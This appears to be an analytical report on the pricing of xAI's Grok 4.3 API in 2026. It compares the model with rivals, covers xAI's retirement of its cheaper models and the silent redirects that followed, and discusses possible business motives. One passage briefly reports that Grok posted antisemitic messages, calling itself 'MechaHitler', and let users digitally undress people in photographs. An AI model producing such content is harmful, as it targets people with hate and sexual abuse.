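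With reasoning turned off, Grok 4.3 scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, 22 points below its launch score. The tests used only 7.8 million output tokens, which cost about $20 at list price. The clearest benefit for users was a shorter wait. Artificial Analysis measured 1.25 seconds before the answer began without reasoning, compared with 7.6 seconds at low effort, 11.4 at medium and 16.3 at high. A customer could reasonably set reasoning to "none" for a chat window or simple sorting, but would pay the full price per token for a much weaker model.

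The effort setting defaults to low, according to Amazon's page and the later copy of OpenRouter's listing. Artificial Analysis did not state the effort level for the score of 53 or the $395 in its launch report, and its later pages treat high, medium and low as separate versions of the model. If the launch results came from a higher setting, a developer using the default would have paid less than those results implied and probably gotten a less capable model.

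## Grok 4.3 against rival models in May 2026

In May 2026, Grok 4.3 cost far less than the leading American models, but several Chinese and smaller American models cost the same or less. The best value depended on the kind of work and how much a customer spent checking the results.

### List prices

Most of the figures below come from the makers' own price lists: OpenAI's *API Pricing*, Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), and the pricing pages of Google, DeepSeek and Kimi (2026). The launch price of DeepSeek V4 Pro comes from Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026), and that of MiniMax M2.7 from VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*. The standard job has 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens.

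| Model | List price | Standard job | Relative to Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | $5/$30 | $1.10 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | $5/$25 | $1.00 | 5.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | $3/$15 | $0.60 | 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | $2/$12 | $0.44 | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, launch price | $1.74/$3.48 | $0.244 | 1.4 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | $1.25/$2.50 | $0.175 | 1.0 |
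| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | $0.95/$4.00 | $0.175 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | $0.75/$4.50 | $0.165 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Google) | $0.50/$3.00 | $0.11 | 0.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, discounted | $0.435/$0.87 | $0.061 | 0.3 |
| MiniMax M2.7 (MiniMax) | $0.30/$1.20 | $0.054 | 0.3 |

The price gap between xAI and OpenAI was much smaller in March, when the standard job cost $0.55 on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and $0.32 on Grok 4.20, a ratio of 1.7. OpenAI then doubled its prices with GPT-5.5 while xAI cut its own, and the ratio rose to 6.3. OpenAI's increase contributed slightly more to the rise than xAI's cut did.

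Shorter answers offset part of OpenAI's price increase. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reports that, in OpenRouter usage logs, GPT-5.5's answers were 19% to 34% shorter than GPT-5.4's when the input exceeded 10,000 tokens. With that reduction, a standard job that took 20,000 output tokens on GPT-5.4 would have cost $0.90 to $0.99 on GPT-5.5, still more than five times Grok 4.3's $0.175.

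DeepSeek V4 Pro appears twice because its price changed within days of its release. DeepSeek, a Chinese startup, released it on April 24 as an open-weight model, which means its parameters are public and any company can run it and sell access. On April 27, DeepSeek announced a 75% discount until May 5, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek cuts V4-Pro prices by 75% and slashes API cache costs* (2026). It later extended the discount to May 31, as Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* notes, and on May 22 made it permanent. Caixin's *DeepSeek Cuts Flagship AI Model Prices by 75% as Funding Round Looms* (2026) described the decision as escalating competition with rivals in China and abroad.

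DeepSeek V4 Pro was therefore cheaper than Grok 4.3 from the day Grok 4.3 went on sale, at about a third of the price for the standard job. Many comparisons showed the opposite. VentureBeat's May 1 table used DeepSeek's launch price and listed V4 Pro as more expensive than Grok 4.3. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Karo Zieminski, 2026) found that price trackers were still quoting the old figures in August, four times too high.

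### Jobs that favored Grok's prices

Grok 4.3's output price was only twice its input price. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, output cost five or six times as much as input, and at Moonshot about four times. Artificial Analysis later put the median for comparable models at $2 for input and $10 for output, so Grok 4.3 was 37.5% cheaper than the median for input and 75% cheaper for output. Its output was even cheaper than that of Gemini 3 Flash, a model Google markets for its speed.

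Grok 4.3 was therefore best suited to jobs with long answers or a lot of reasoning. It tied with Kimi K2.6 on the standard job only because that job used five input tokens per output token, the exact ratio at which the two models cost the same. Kimi was cheaper for jobs with proportionally more input, and Grok for those with more output. Grok's early customers on OpenRouter sent about 13 input tokens for each output token, and that traffic would have cost about 13% less at Kimi's prices. Gemini 3 Flash was cheaper than Grok unless a job produced more than 1.5 output tokens per input token, which is rare.

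VentureBeat ranked models by the sum of their input and output prices, which was $3.75 for Grok 4.3 and $6.00 for Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The sum weights input and output equally, so it favors models with cheap output. Haiku 4.5 charged $1 for input and $5 for output, and would have cost slightly less than Grok on the OpenRouter traffic.

Caching makes Grok more competitive again because it reduces the charge for input, leaving output as the larger part of the bill. If 80,000 of the standard job's input tokens came from the cache, the job cost $0.091 on Grok 4.3, $0.112 on Kimi K2.6 and $0.74 on GPT-5.5. DeepSeek was the exception, charging $0.003625 per million cached tokens, about a fifty-fifth of xAI's rate, and less than 3 cents for the same job.

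xAI also charged less for web searches, at $5 per 1,000, than OpenAI ($10) or Google ($14 after 5,000 free prompts a month). Ten searches added $0.05 to a job on Grok and $0.14 on Gemini 3 Flash, enough to eliminate Gemini's price advantage on the standard job. However, xAI billed the text that searches returned as input, while OpenAI did not charge for it.

Grok 4.3's price advantage over Anthropic's models shrank on very long requests. xAI doubled its rates once a request reached 200,000 input tokens, while Anthropic charged the same rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 at any length. A single request with a million input tokens cost $2.50 on Grok 4.3, 17% less than the $3.00 it cost on Sonnet 4.6. VentureBeat called Grok 4.3 a clear front-runner for companies that wanted to process a million tokens of legal documents at a fraction of Anthropic's or OpenAI's price, but a company had to split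 the documents into requests below the threshold to get the $1.25 price.

### The cost of running the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis's bills for running its Intelligence Index, which reflect token use as well as price, put the American flagships even further from Grok 4.3. The Decoder gives the figures from the launch:

| Model | Intelligence Index | Cost to run the index | Relative to Grok 4.3 |
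|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60 | $3,959 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57 | $4,811 | 12.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53 | $395 | 1.0 |

Price alone cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.7. Its input cost four times as much as Grok's and its output ten times as much, so the same number of input and output tokens would have cost at most ten times as much. Even if the whole bill had been for output, Opus would have needed about 22% more tokens than Grok to account for the gap. Part of the reason may be how Opus 4.7 splits text into tokens. According to Finout's *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance (2026)* (2026), a guide from a vendor of cost-management software, Claude models from 4.7 onward turn the same text into about 30% more tokens than earlier ones did, which makes that text cost about 30% more at the same price per token.

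GPT-5.5 probably also used more tokens than Grok, though the evidence is weaker. If both models had used the same number of input and output tokens, GPT-5.5's bill would have been four to twelve times Grok's. A bill ten times as large would require about three output tokens for every two input tokens, which is unlikely for an index that includes agent tests, since these use a lot of input.

Artificial Analysis placed Grok 4.3 "comfortably on the Pareto frontier", which means that no model with a score of 53 or more cost less to run. Opus 4.7 was off the frontier because GPT-5.5 scored three points higher and cost $852 less. GPT-5.5 was on the frontier as the top scorer, but it cost ten times as much as Grok. Moving from Grok to GPT-5.5 added seven points for $3,564, or about $509 a point, compared with about $7 a point for Grok's 53. Whether the extra seven points are worth that much depends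 on whether they reflect better performance on the work a customer needs done.

Grok shared the frontier with other models. In a comparison of open-weight models with leading proprietary ones, also dated April 30, Artificial Analysis put Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro on the frontier and DeepSeek V4 Pro just below it. If the firm calculated DeepSeek's cost at the launch price, the 75% discount would easily have been enough to move the model onto the frontier.

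MiniMax M2.7 was probably a cheaper choice for customers who could accept a slightly lower score. *Precios públicos de API LLM*, a price tracker, lists it at 49.6 on the index, about three points below Grok 4.3. Artificial Analysis found that the two models used a similar number of output tokens. If their input was similar too, running the index on M2.7 at its list price would have cost between $95 and $190.

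### "5x cheaper" than Sonnet 4.6

Bindu Reddy, who runs the business software company Abacus AI, wrote on X that Grok 4.3 was "as smart as Sonnet 4.6 and 5x cheaper and faster", according to VentureBeat. The claim about intelligence fits the index, where Grok 4.3 scored just above Sonnet 4.6.

The price claim is too generous for most work. Sonnet 4.6 charged 2.4 times as much as Grok for input and six times as much for output, so the true ratio lies somewhere between the two:

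| Job | Sonnet 4.6 | Grok 4.3 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only, 100,000 tokens | $0.30 | $0.125 | 2.4 |
| One day of early OpenRouter traffic | $5,754 | $1,994 | 2.9 |
| Standard job | $0.60 | $0.175 | 3.4 |
| Standard job, 80,000 input tokens cached | $0.384 | $0.091 | 4.2 |
| Output only, 20,000 tokens | $0.30 | $0.05 | 6.0 |

Without caching, a job had to generate about 1.3 output tokens for every input token before Grok was five times cheaper than Sonnet. Writing a long report from a short instruction would meet that threshold, unlike answering questions about a contract. Reddy may have added the input and output prices together, as VentureBeat's table does, which gives $18 for Sonnet and $3.75 for Grok, a ratio of 4.8.

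These ratios assume that both models use the same number of tokens. Artificial Analysis called Grok 4.3 less verbose than other leading models, so the real saving may have been larger than the difference in list prices. A buyer in May could fairly have expected Grok 4.3 to be about three times cheaper, with a larger saving on long answers.

### What the models did well and badly

Grok 4.3's results were unusually uneven across kinds of work, which an average such as the Intelligence Index can hide. Vals AI ranked it first on two of its professional tests, CaseLaw v2 and CorpFin. CaseLaw v2 asks questions about court decisions, and Grok 4.3 answered 79.3% correctly. CorpFin covers corporate finance documents. For these tasks, Grok 4.3 cost less and performed better than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

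The model ranked first with a score of 79.3%, but about one in five of its answers was wrong, so a lawyer would still have to read them all.

Vals AI found Grok 4.3 weak at mathematical proofs and general coding. It scored 11% on ProofBench and, according to The Decoder, placed 13th in coding. AWS's *Grok 4.3 from xAI now available in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) recommended the model for case law research and questions about financial documents, where Vals AI had ranked it first. It also recommended the model for web development, which fits less well with the coding result.

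Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, tests whether a model keeps working sensibly over a long period. Grok 4.3 sat idle for days in the simulation, and Andon Labs described it as having "narcolepsy problems". An idle model uses few tokens, so this kind of failure can make it look inexpensive. But a low daily cost is worth little to a company if its unattended agent stops working.

The largest measured gap with GPT-5.5 was in office work. On GDPval-AA, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting scored 1776, which was 276 Elo points above Grok 4.3. The standard formula converts that gap into an expected win rate for Grok:

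1 ÷ (1 + 10^(276 ÷ 400)) = 0.17

Grok's work should therefore win about 17% of direct comparisons, though a losing document may still be good enough to use. Grok 4.3 also rated above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although Gemini scored four points higher on the overall index. Gemini cost 2.5 times as much for the standard job, so Grok was the better buy of the two for office work.

### Cost per accepted result

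For the price of one standard job on GPT-5.5, a customer could run the same job six times on Grok 4.3. That is only a bargain if somebody can tell cheaply which of the six results is good. A person's time often costs more than the tokens, so a useful comparison has to include it:

cost per accepted result = (model cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

Like Moon's cost per correct answer, this charges failed attempts to the successful ones, but it adds the cost of checking.

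Suppose that Grok 4.3 succeeds on 60% of a company's tasks and GPT-5.5 on 90%, and that checking a result costs $2, or two minutes of work at $60 an hour. Both success rates are invented. With the standard job as the model cost, the results are

Grok 4.3: ($0.175 + $2) ÷ 0.60 = $3.63

GPT-5.5: ($1.10 + $2) ÷ 0.90 = $3.44

The model with the much higher price is 5% cheaper. Changing only the cost of checking gives a different winner:

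| Cost of checking one result | Grok 4.3, 60% success | GPT-5.5, 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0.29 | $1.22 |
| $0.50 | $1.13 | $1.78 |
| $2 | $3.63 | $3.44 |
| $10 | $16.96 | $12.33 |

The two models break even when checking an attempt costs about $1.68. Grok is cheaper overall when checking costs less than that, such as for code that an automatic test can verify or labels that a clerk can confirm at a glance. When checking costs more, Grok's extra failed attempts waste enough expensive human time to make GPT-5.5 the cheaper choice. For a contract review that takes a lawyer ten minutes to check, saving 90 cents on tokens isn't worthwhile unless the cheaper model is nearly as accurate.

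If checking costs $2, Grok would need a success rate of only 63% to match GPT-5.5, so a small error in the estimate can reverse the choice. A trial on 100 tasks would not settle the choice, because a measured rate of 60% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way. Telling 60% from 63% with any confidence would take roughly 1,000 tasks. The choice also depends on token use. If GPT-5.5 cost ten times as much as Grok on these tasks, as it did on the Intelligence Index, its cost per accepted result would rise to $4.17 and Grok would be cheaper.

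Grok's measured scores allow a clearer comparison than the invented ones. If checking each answer costs $2, an accepted answer from Grok would cost $2.74 at its CaseLaw accuracy of 79.3%, while one from GPT-5.5 would cost $3.10 even if it never made a mistake. At Grok's ProofBench score of 11%, an accepted proof would cost $19.77, and GPT-5.5 would be cheaper if it solved at least 16% of the problems. Both calculations use the standard job's token counts, and real proofs would probably need more tokens.

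The formula assumes that the checker catches every failure. The consequences of any wrong answers it misses add to the cost, and they add more for the model that fails more often.

The same arithmetic limits the advantage of models priced below Grok. DeepSeek V4 Pro at its discounted price saved 11 cents on the standard job compared with Grok. If checking cost $2 and DeepSeek succeeded 60% of the time, Grok would have needed a success rate of only 63.3% to make up the difference. Without any checking, Grok would have had to succeed almost three times as often as DeepSeek, which is impossible when DeepSeek's rate is 60%.

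## The withdrawal of xAI's cheapest models in May 2026

At noon Pacific time on May 15, 2026, two weeks after Grok 4.3 went on sale, xAI retired its cheapest models, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok Code Fast 1, along with an image model and the much more expensive Grok 3 and Grok 4. xAI counted these as eight models because it sold Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1 Fast both with and without reasoning. According to *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026*, xAI's guide for affected customers, developers could keep using the old names in their software, but Grok 4.3 would answer most of those requests at Grok 4.3's prices.

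### Who paid more and who paid less

The table below compares the cost of the standard job before and after the change, assuming the new model uses the same number of tokens. The old prices of Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok Code Fast 1 match those in *All xAI Grok API Plans & Pricing* on CostBench, a price-comparison site.

| Retired model | Old price | Replacement and price | Job before | Job after | Change |
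|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1 Fast | $0.20/$0.50 | Grok 4.3, $1.25/$2.50 | $0.03 | $0.175 | +483% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | $0.20/$1.50 | Grok Build 0.1, $1/$2 | $0.05 | $0.14 | +180% |
| Grok 3, Grok 4 | $3/$15 | Grok 4.3, $1.25/$2.50 | $0.60 | $0.175 | −71% |

After the withdrawal, customers of the Fast models paid almost six times as much for the standard job, because ordinary input cost 6.25 times as much and output five times as much. Shorter answers could not offset the increase, since the job's input alone now cost $0.125, more than four times the entire old bill.

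The increase was smaller for requests with between 128,000 and 200,000 input tokens, because Grok 4 Fast's rates doubled at 128,000 and Grok 4.3's at 200,000. The price of a request with 150,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens roughly tripled, from $0.08 to about $0.24. Requests of more than a million tokens, which the Fast models could handle, did not fit into Grok 4.3's context window.

The redirect lowered the per-token price for customers still using Grok 3 or Grok 4, but they could have got the same saving by switching to Grok 4.3 on April 30, or a smaller one by switching to Grok 4.20 in March. Customers of the Fast models had no equally cheap xAI model to switch to.

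### The "83%" price cut

Some coverage presented the new price as a far larger cut than the one from Grok 4.20. *xAI Launches Grok 4.3 API With 83% Price Cut* (2026), a news item dated May 21, describes $1.25/$2.50 as 83% below "previous pricing". The figure matches the fall from Grok 4's output price:

($15.00 − $2.50) ÷ $15.00 = 83.3%

A Grok 4 customer's bill could fall by 83% only if it was all for output, because the input price fell by 58%. The saving was 71% on the standard job and 65% at 13 input tokens per output token, the ratio for Grok 4.3's early customers on OpenRouter. Grok 4 was also an odd baseline, since it had not been xAI's top model since March. For Fast customers, the output price had just risen by 400%.

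### Grok Code Fast 1 and its replacement

xAI's guide is inconsistent about Grok Code Fast 1. Its opening paragraphs direct every retired text model to Grok 4.3, but its table directs this one to Grok Build 0.1, a newer model trained for coding agents. The dates suggest an explanation. xAI opened early access to Grok Build 0.1 on May 19, four days after the retirement, and updated the guide on May 20. Requests may therefore have gone to Grok 4.3 for the first few days. FlareCanary, in *xAI retired 8 Grok models on May 15*, reports that customers paid Grok 4.3's rates for them, which would put the standard job at $0.175 instead of $0.14.

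xAI's *Grok Build 0.1 on API* (2026) announced the replacement's public beta on May 29, at $1/$2 (input/output). It called the model "speedy" and "economical", the same words xAI had used for Grok Code Fast 1. The new model cost five times as much as the old one for input and a third more for output.

The price of cached input rose most, from $0.02 per million tokens to the $0.20 listed in xAI's *Models*, a price list from the summer. With 90,000 of the standard job's 100,000 input tokens cached, a common share for coding agents, the cost doubled from 3.4 cents to 6.8. The increase was larger when an agent reread a lot of code to make a small change, as agents often do. With only 1,000 output tokens, the cost of the same request rose from about half a cent to 3 cents, more than five times as much.

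### Different answers without an error

The replacement also changed how much reasoning customers got. xAI sent requests for Grok 4 and the reasoning versions of the Fast models to Grok 4.3 at low effort. It sent requests for Grok 3 and the non-reasoning versions to Grok 4.3 with reasoning off. At that setting, Grok 4.3 had scored 22 points below its launch result on the Intelligence Index. Developers who wanted medium or high effort had to set it themselves.

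A program that requested "grok-4-fast-reasoning" received a normal reply from a different model, with no error to alert the developer. FlareCanary, which sells software for monitoring APIs, describes several ways this could go unnoticed. An answer could differ in substance but still pass all format checks. A company that calculated its spending from the model names in its own requests would keep applying the old price. Some companies had also set a Fast model as a cheap backup for when their main model was overloaded, and that backup was now Grok 4.3 at full price.

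These warnings are reasonable, but FlareCanary gives no measurements to support its claim that answers became measurably worse on hard cases. Grok 4.3 is a newer and generally stronger model, so at low effort it may have done better than Grok 4 Fast did with full reasoning. FlareCanary also calls the invoice the first sign of the higher price, but xAI had been returning the exact cost with every response since April 30, so a customer who recorded that figure could have seen the increase the same afternoon.

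### The notice to customers

xAI had told its customers to expect something else. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reproduces the notice that xAI sent out on the night of May 5, which stated that after May 15 requests to the retired models "will no longer work". The guide promised the opposite: the old names would keep working, and customers who did nothing would pay Grok 4.3's prices. xAI added the redirects in a later update to its documentation, according to *LLM providers are retiring models faster than you can migrate*, a developer's blog post.

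The redirect spared customers an outage, and xAI warned of "unexpected cost increases" in its guide and advised choosing a replacement before the deadline. But someone who had read only the notice could have left an unimportant program running, expecting it to stop by itself. It would instead have kept running at nearly six times the cost. xAI's guide still listed the redirects on September 2, months after the withdrawal.

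Willison wrote that xAI gave two weeks' notice, while the developer counted nine days in a blog post. Nine is closer, since the night of May 5 to noon on May 15 is about nine and a half days. Other companies were also retiring models that spring, but Google, for example, had closed Gemini 2.0 Flash to new customers on March 6 and would not shut it down before June 1. xAI later gave two months' notice for an image model, announcing on September 2 that it would retire the model on November 2. The replacement cost less.

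xAI said in the guide that it was retiring the models "to focus fully on our newest generation", and gave no other reason there. Willison wondered whether the retired models had been running in the data center that xAI had just leased to Anthropic.

### SpeechMap's complaint

One of the angriest reactions came from the developer of SpeechMap, a research project that tests how language models respond to requests for contentious writing. A judge model classifies the responses, and judging had accounted for about a third of the project's spending. In March it replaced its judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, with Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly to save money. The average cost of judging one model's responses fell by 93%, from $9.91 to $0.66.

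Before switching to Grok 4.1 Fast as its judge, SpeechMap tested candidate judges on 500 sample responses and reviewed 60 disputed cases by hand. It then had Grok 4.1 Fast rejudge its whole collection of 569,000 responses from 269 models, which changed about 5% of the verdicts. SpeechMap preferred a commercial model partly because companies typically keep such models available for a long time, but xAI retired Grok 4.1 Fast four days short of six months after releasing it.

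The developer complained on X that xAI had offered no fast, cheap alternative, and concluded, "I will never depend on one of your products again."

At Grok 4.3's prices, the same tokens would have cost SpeechMap between $3.30 and $4.13 per model judged if none of the input was cached, still less than half of what it had paid for GPT-4o. Consistency is a larger problem than price for a project like this. SpeechMap had found that any two judges disagree on a substantial share of responses, so a redirect to Grok 4.3 could have shifted its results again even if the models it was testing hadn't changed. SpeechMap would have had to repeat the checks it had just finished.

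### Grok 4.20's new price

xAI kept Grok 4.20 available and cut its price to $1.25/$2.50, the same as Grok 4.3's. The cut came around the time of Grok 4.3's release. Price Per Token's tracker page from the morning of May 1, *X Ai API Pricing (Updated 2026)*, already shows Grok 4.20 at the lower price. VentureBeat's article of the same day, *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price*, calls $2/$6 Grok 4.20's "initial" price.

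The tracker also listed a second xAI model, still at $2/$6. This was probably the multi-agent version of Grok 4.20, because *Token Ledger Digest* (4663437Mehdi, 2026), a daily log of price changes, recorded that model's drop from $2/$6 to $1.25/$2.50 on June 16. The price may have changed somewhat earlier, since such trackers often record changes late.

Customers who stayed with Grok 4.20 therefore got the full 45% saving on the standard job without changing models. This suited those who had chosen it because it was still more likely than Grok 4.3 to abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. Without the cut, few other customers would have had a reason to keep paying more for the weaker model.

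### xAI's lowest and average prices

xAI's lowest text price rose from $0.20/$0.50 to $1.25/$2.50 on May 15, then fell to $1/$2 when Grok Build 0.1 opened to the public two weeks later. Its highest price also fell in May. CostBench's *xAI Grok API Price History* recorded prices from $0.20 to $30 (Grok 4's output rate for long requests) per million tokens on May 17, when xAI had evidently not yet updated its pricing page, and from $1.25 to $2.50 on May 23. By October 10, xAI's *Pricing* no longer listed Grok Build 0.1, so the lowest text price was again $1.25/$2.50.

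Other companies still sold models in the price range xAI had left. VentureBeat's May 1 table lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 Flash at $0.10/$0.30. At that price, the standard job cost 1.6 cents, about half of what it had cost on Grok 4.1 Fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that on July 30 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its smallest current model, by roughly 80% to $0.20/$1.20. The standard job then cost 4.4 cents on Luna, a quarter of its price on Grok 4.3.

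xAI's average price fell or rose depending on how one averages. At the start of May, the standard job cost an average of $0.24 across Grok 3, Grok 4, the two Fast models, Grok Code Fast 1, Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3. At the end of the month it cost $0.16 across Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 and Grok Build 0.1, about 31% less. But this counts a model that hardly anyone used as heavily as a popular one.

A standard job cost 14.5 cents more on Grok 4.3 than on a Fast model, and 42.5 cents less than on Grok 3 or Grok 4. The average bill for affected customers therefore rose if they had been running more than about three Fast jobs for every job on Grok 3 or Grok 4. That seems likely, because developers tend to choose cheap models for high-volume work, and by May there was little reason to use Grok 3 or Grok 4.

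## Why xAI priced low, and whether customers came

Commentators offered several explanations for Grok 4.3's low price. xAI may have wanted buyers who do not need the best model, or it may have had to discount a weaker model with a damaged reputation. It may also have had idle machines to use, or have accepted losses to gain customers before SpaceX's stock-market listing. These motives can overlap, and some have better public evidence than others.

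### Buyers who do not need the best model

VentureBeat's *xAI launches Grok 4.3 at an aggressively low price* called the release a "calculated bet" that customers wanted specialized skill and low cost more than an all-round model. On this view, xAI was trying to become the "value" choice for companies that make legal and financial software.

Many buyers choose models less capable than the best available. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines usage on OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure. In December 2025, about nine in ten tokens on OpenRouter went to models that scored 60 or less on the then-current Intelligence Index, while the best model scored over 70. On average, programmers used the most capable models and translators used the least capable.

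The same data suggest that $1.25/$2.50 was an ordinary price. OpenRouter's customers paid an average of about $1 per million input tokens in 2025 and between $2 and $4 per million output tokens. For legal work, one of the uses VentureBeat had in mind, the average input price late that year was $0.16, and Grok 4.3 cost almost eight times as much. The Fast models, at $0.20, were much closer to that average.

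OpenRouter attracts many small software developers, and a large law firm might well find $1.25 cheap compared with Anthropic's prices. But Demirer and colleagues also found that open-weight models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same test scores. VentureBeat's explanation is therefore most plausible for companies that wanted a low price but would not use open-weight models, many of which come from China.

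### A discount for a weaker and less trusted model

xAI may also have priced low because Grok had fallen behind. VentureBeat reported that many rivals had overtaken it on performance and that developers increasingly knew the brand for its low price. The company was also in upheaval. Nine of Musk's eleven co-founders had left by mid-March, according to Fortune (2026), and VentureBeat reported in May that none remained. Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it. He also admitted that Grok was behind in coding, as Futurism's *Back to One* reports.

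VentureBeat thought two Grok scandals were nearly certain to make some companies hesitate. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". In January 2026, it began letting users digitally undress people in photographs, which led to investigations.

Across 152 models, Demirer and colleagues found that each extra point on the Intelligence Index went with an input price 3% to 5% higher, depending on what else they controlled for. At that rate, Grok 4.3's seven-point deficit against GPT-5.5 would justify an input price 18% to 31% lower, but its price was 75% lower. Grok was 50% cheaper even than GPT-5.4, which cost half as much as GPT-5.5. The index had changed since December, so this estimate is approximate, but test scores probably account for less than half of the discount.

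Distrust might explain some of the rest, although the timing fits poorly. xAI launched Grok 4 at $3/$15 in the same month as the antisemitic posts, and it introduced the Fast models at $0.20/$0.50 months before the deepfake scandal. Low prices also do little to overcome distrust, since a bank worried about its reputation is unlikely to choose Grok 4.3 over GPT-5.5 to save 93 cents on the standard job.

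### Spare machines and the Colossus leases

xAI had built more computing capacity than Grok seemed to need. The Information reported in May that OpenAI's and Anthropic's servers were overflowing, while xAI's "aren't as busy". Consumer demand had turned down sharply. Grok's share of the chatbot app market reached 15.2% early in the year, up from 1.6% a year before, according to Fortune (2026). By May, monthly downloads had fallen by more than half from January's peak of 20 million, as Krietzberg, in *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?*, reports.

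Spare machines would make a low API price easier to afford, though those articles were not about API prices. A company pays for a chip whether or not it is used, so answering one more request on an idle chip costs little beyond electricity, and almost any price brings in extra money.

This explanation became much weaker six days after the launch. On May 6, xAI announced that it was leasing Anthropic all of Colossus 1, its Memphis data center, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic also booked capacity in the larger Colossus 2, and Google bought capacity from xAI, according to a June update by Willison. If xAI can rent its machines to other companies, it gives up that rent when it uses them for Grok.

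Anthropic's rent for both sites is $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while capacity grew, according to SpaceX's stock-market filing, quoted in the online discussion *SpaceX S-1*. For Colossus alone, the investor Cathie Wood, a longtime supporter of Musk, estimated revenue of $5 billion to $6 billion a year or more, according to Krietzberg. Her estimate comes to about $2.60 to $3.10 per chip per hour if Colossus 1's 220,000 chips run around the clock.

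Grok 4.3 would have to earn at least that much to be the better use of a chip. The early traffic on OpenRouter was worth an average of $1.34 per million tokens at list price, counting input and output together. At the lower rent, the break-even point is

$2.60 ÷ $1.34 = 1.9 million tokens per chip per hour

At the higher rent it is 2.3 million tokens an hour. With the same mix of tokens at the Fast models' prices, a chip would have to process 12 to 14 million an hour. Smaller models process more tokens per hour, but xAI does not publish its rates, so the calculation cannot show which models were worth serving. Still, needing that much volume gave xAI a reason to stop selling very cheap tokens once it had a tenant. xAI sent the notice retiring the Fast models the night before it announced the lease.

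xAI probably knew about this alternative when it set Grok 4.3's price. Musk wrote after the announcement that he had spent much of the previous week with senior people at Anthropic, which puts those meetings close to April 30. xAI had also already sold some capacity to the coding company Cursor.

Spare capacity could still explain part of the price. A lease covers many machines at once, while demand for Grok varies from hour to hour. xAI needs enough machines for its busiest times, and low-priced requests can use some of them when demand is lower.

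But xAI evidently did not expect cheap API access to use all of Colossus 1's capacity. Musk said he was willing to lease the site because training had moved to Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware reports that the site's mixture of chip types made it inefficient for training Grok, and that Anthropic would use it to run finished models. xAI could have used it to run Grok instead. TechCrunch's *Is xAI a neocloud now?* contrasts the lease with Google's decision to keep chips for its own AI products when capacity was short, at the expense of cloud revenue.

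### What the 11% figure measured

The much-repeated 11% figure for xAI's GPUs came from an internal memo and, according to The Information, referred to model FLOPs utilization. This measure compares the calculations that chips perform for a model with their theoretical maximum. A chip can run all day and still have a low utilization figure, for example because it spends much of its time waiting for data from other chips. The 11% therefore doesn't show that most of xAI's machines were idle, although Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* treated it as the equivalent of about 60,000 working chips.

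No company comes close to 100%. Uptime Institute's *GPU utilization is a confusing metric* (2025) reports that well-optimized models reach 35% to 45% while the servers are running, and that training servers run about 80% of the time. A researcher at a rival company told The Information that most of xAI's competitors struggled to pass 40%, but that 11% was appallingly low.

The 11% figure is therefore mainly evidence of inefficient work. It may include some idle time, since chips that ran 80% of the time at 14% efficiency would also average 11%. Had it been 40%, xAI could have done the same work with little more than a quarter of the chips. But xAI would have had to fix its software first, so the remaining chips were not spare machines that could serve Grok customers cheaply in April.

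### Selling at a loss before the stock-market listing

SpaceX filed publicly for its listing on May 20, less than three weeks after Grok 4.3's release, and presented itself to investors largely as an AI company. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026) reports that AI made up 93% of the market SpaceX hoped to address, with most of that in business applications. A fast-growing API would have strengthened that pitch, so xAI had a motive to attract customers with low prices. It had done this before with Grok Code Fast 1, whose rapid success Demirer and colleagues attribute to partnerships with coding apps and subsidized prices.

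SpaceX's accounts don't show whether xAI lost money on API sales. xAI lost $6.4 billion on revenue of $3.2 billion in 2025, compared with a loss of $1.56 billion on revenue of $2.62 billion in 2024, according to *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the figures for both years include the social network X. The revenue therefore includes X's advertising and subscriptions, and the loss includes the cost of training models.

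The AI business lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*, but that quarter ended a month before Grok 4.3 went on sale. Spending on data centers and equipment was larger, at $12.7 billion in 2025, according to the investor Tunguz, and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Companies record such spending as a cost over the life of the equipment, so much of it will reduce later results.

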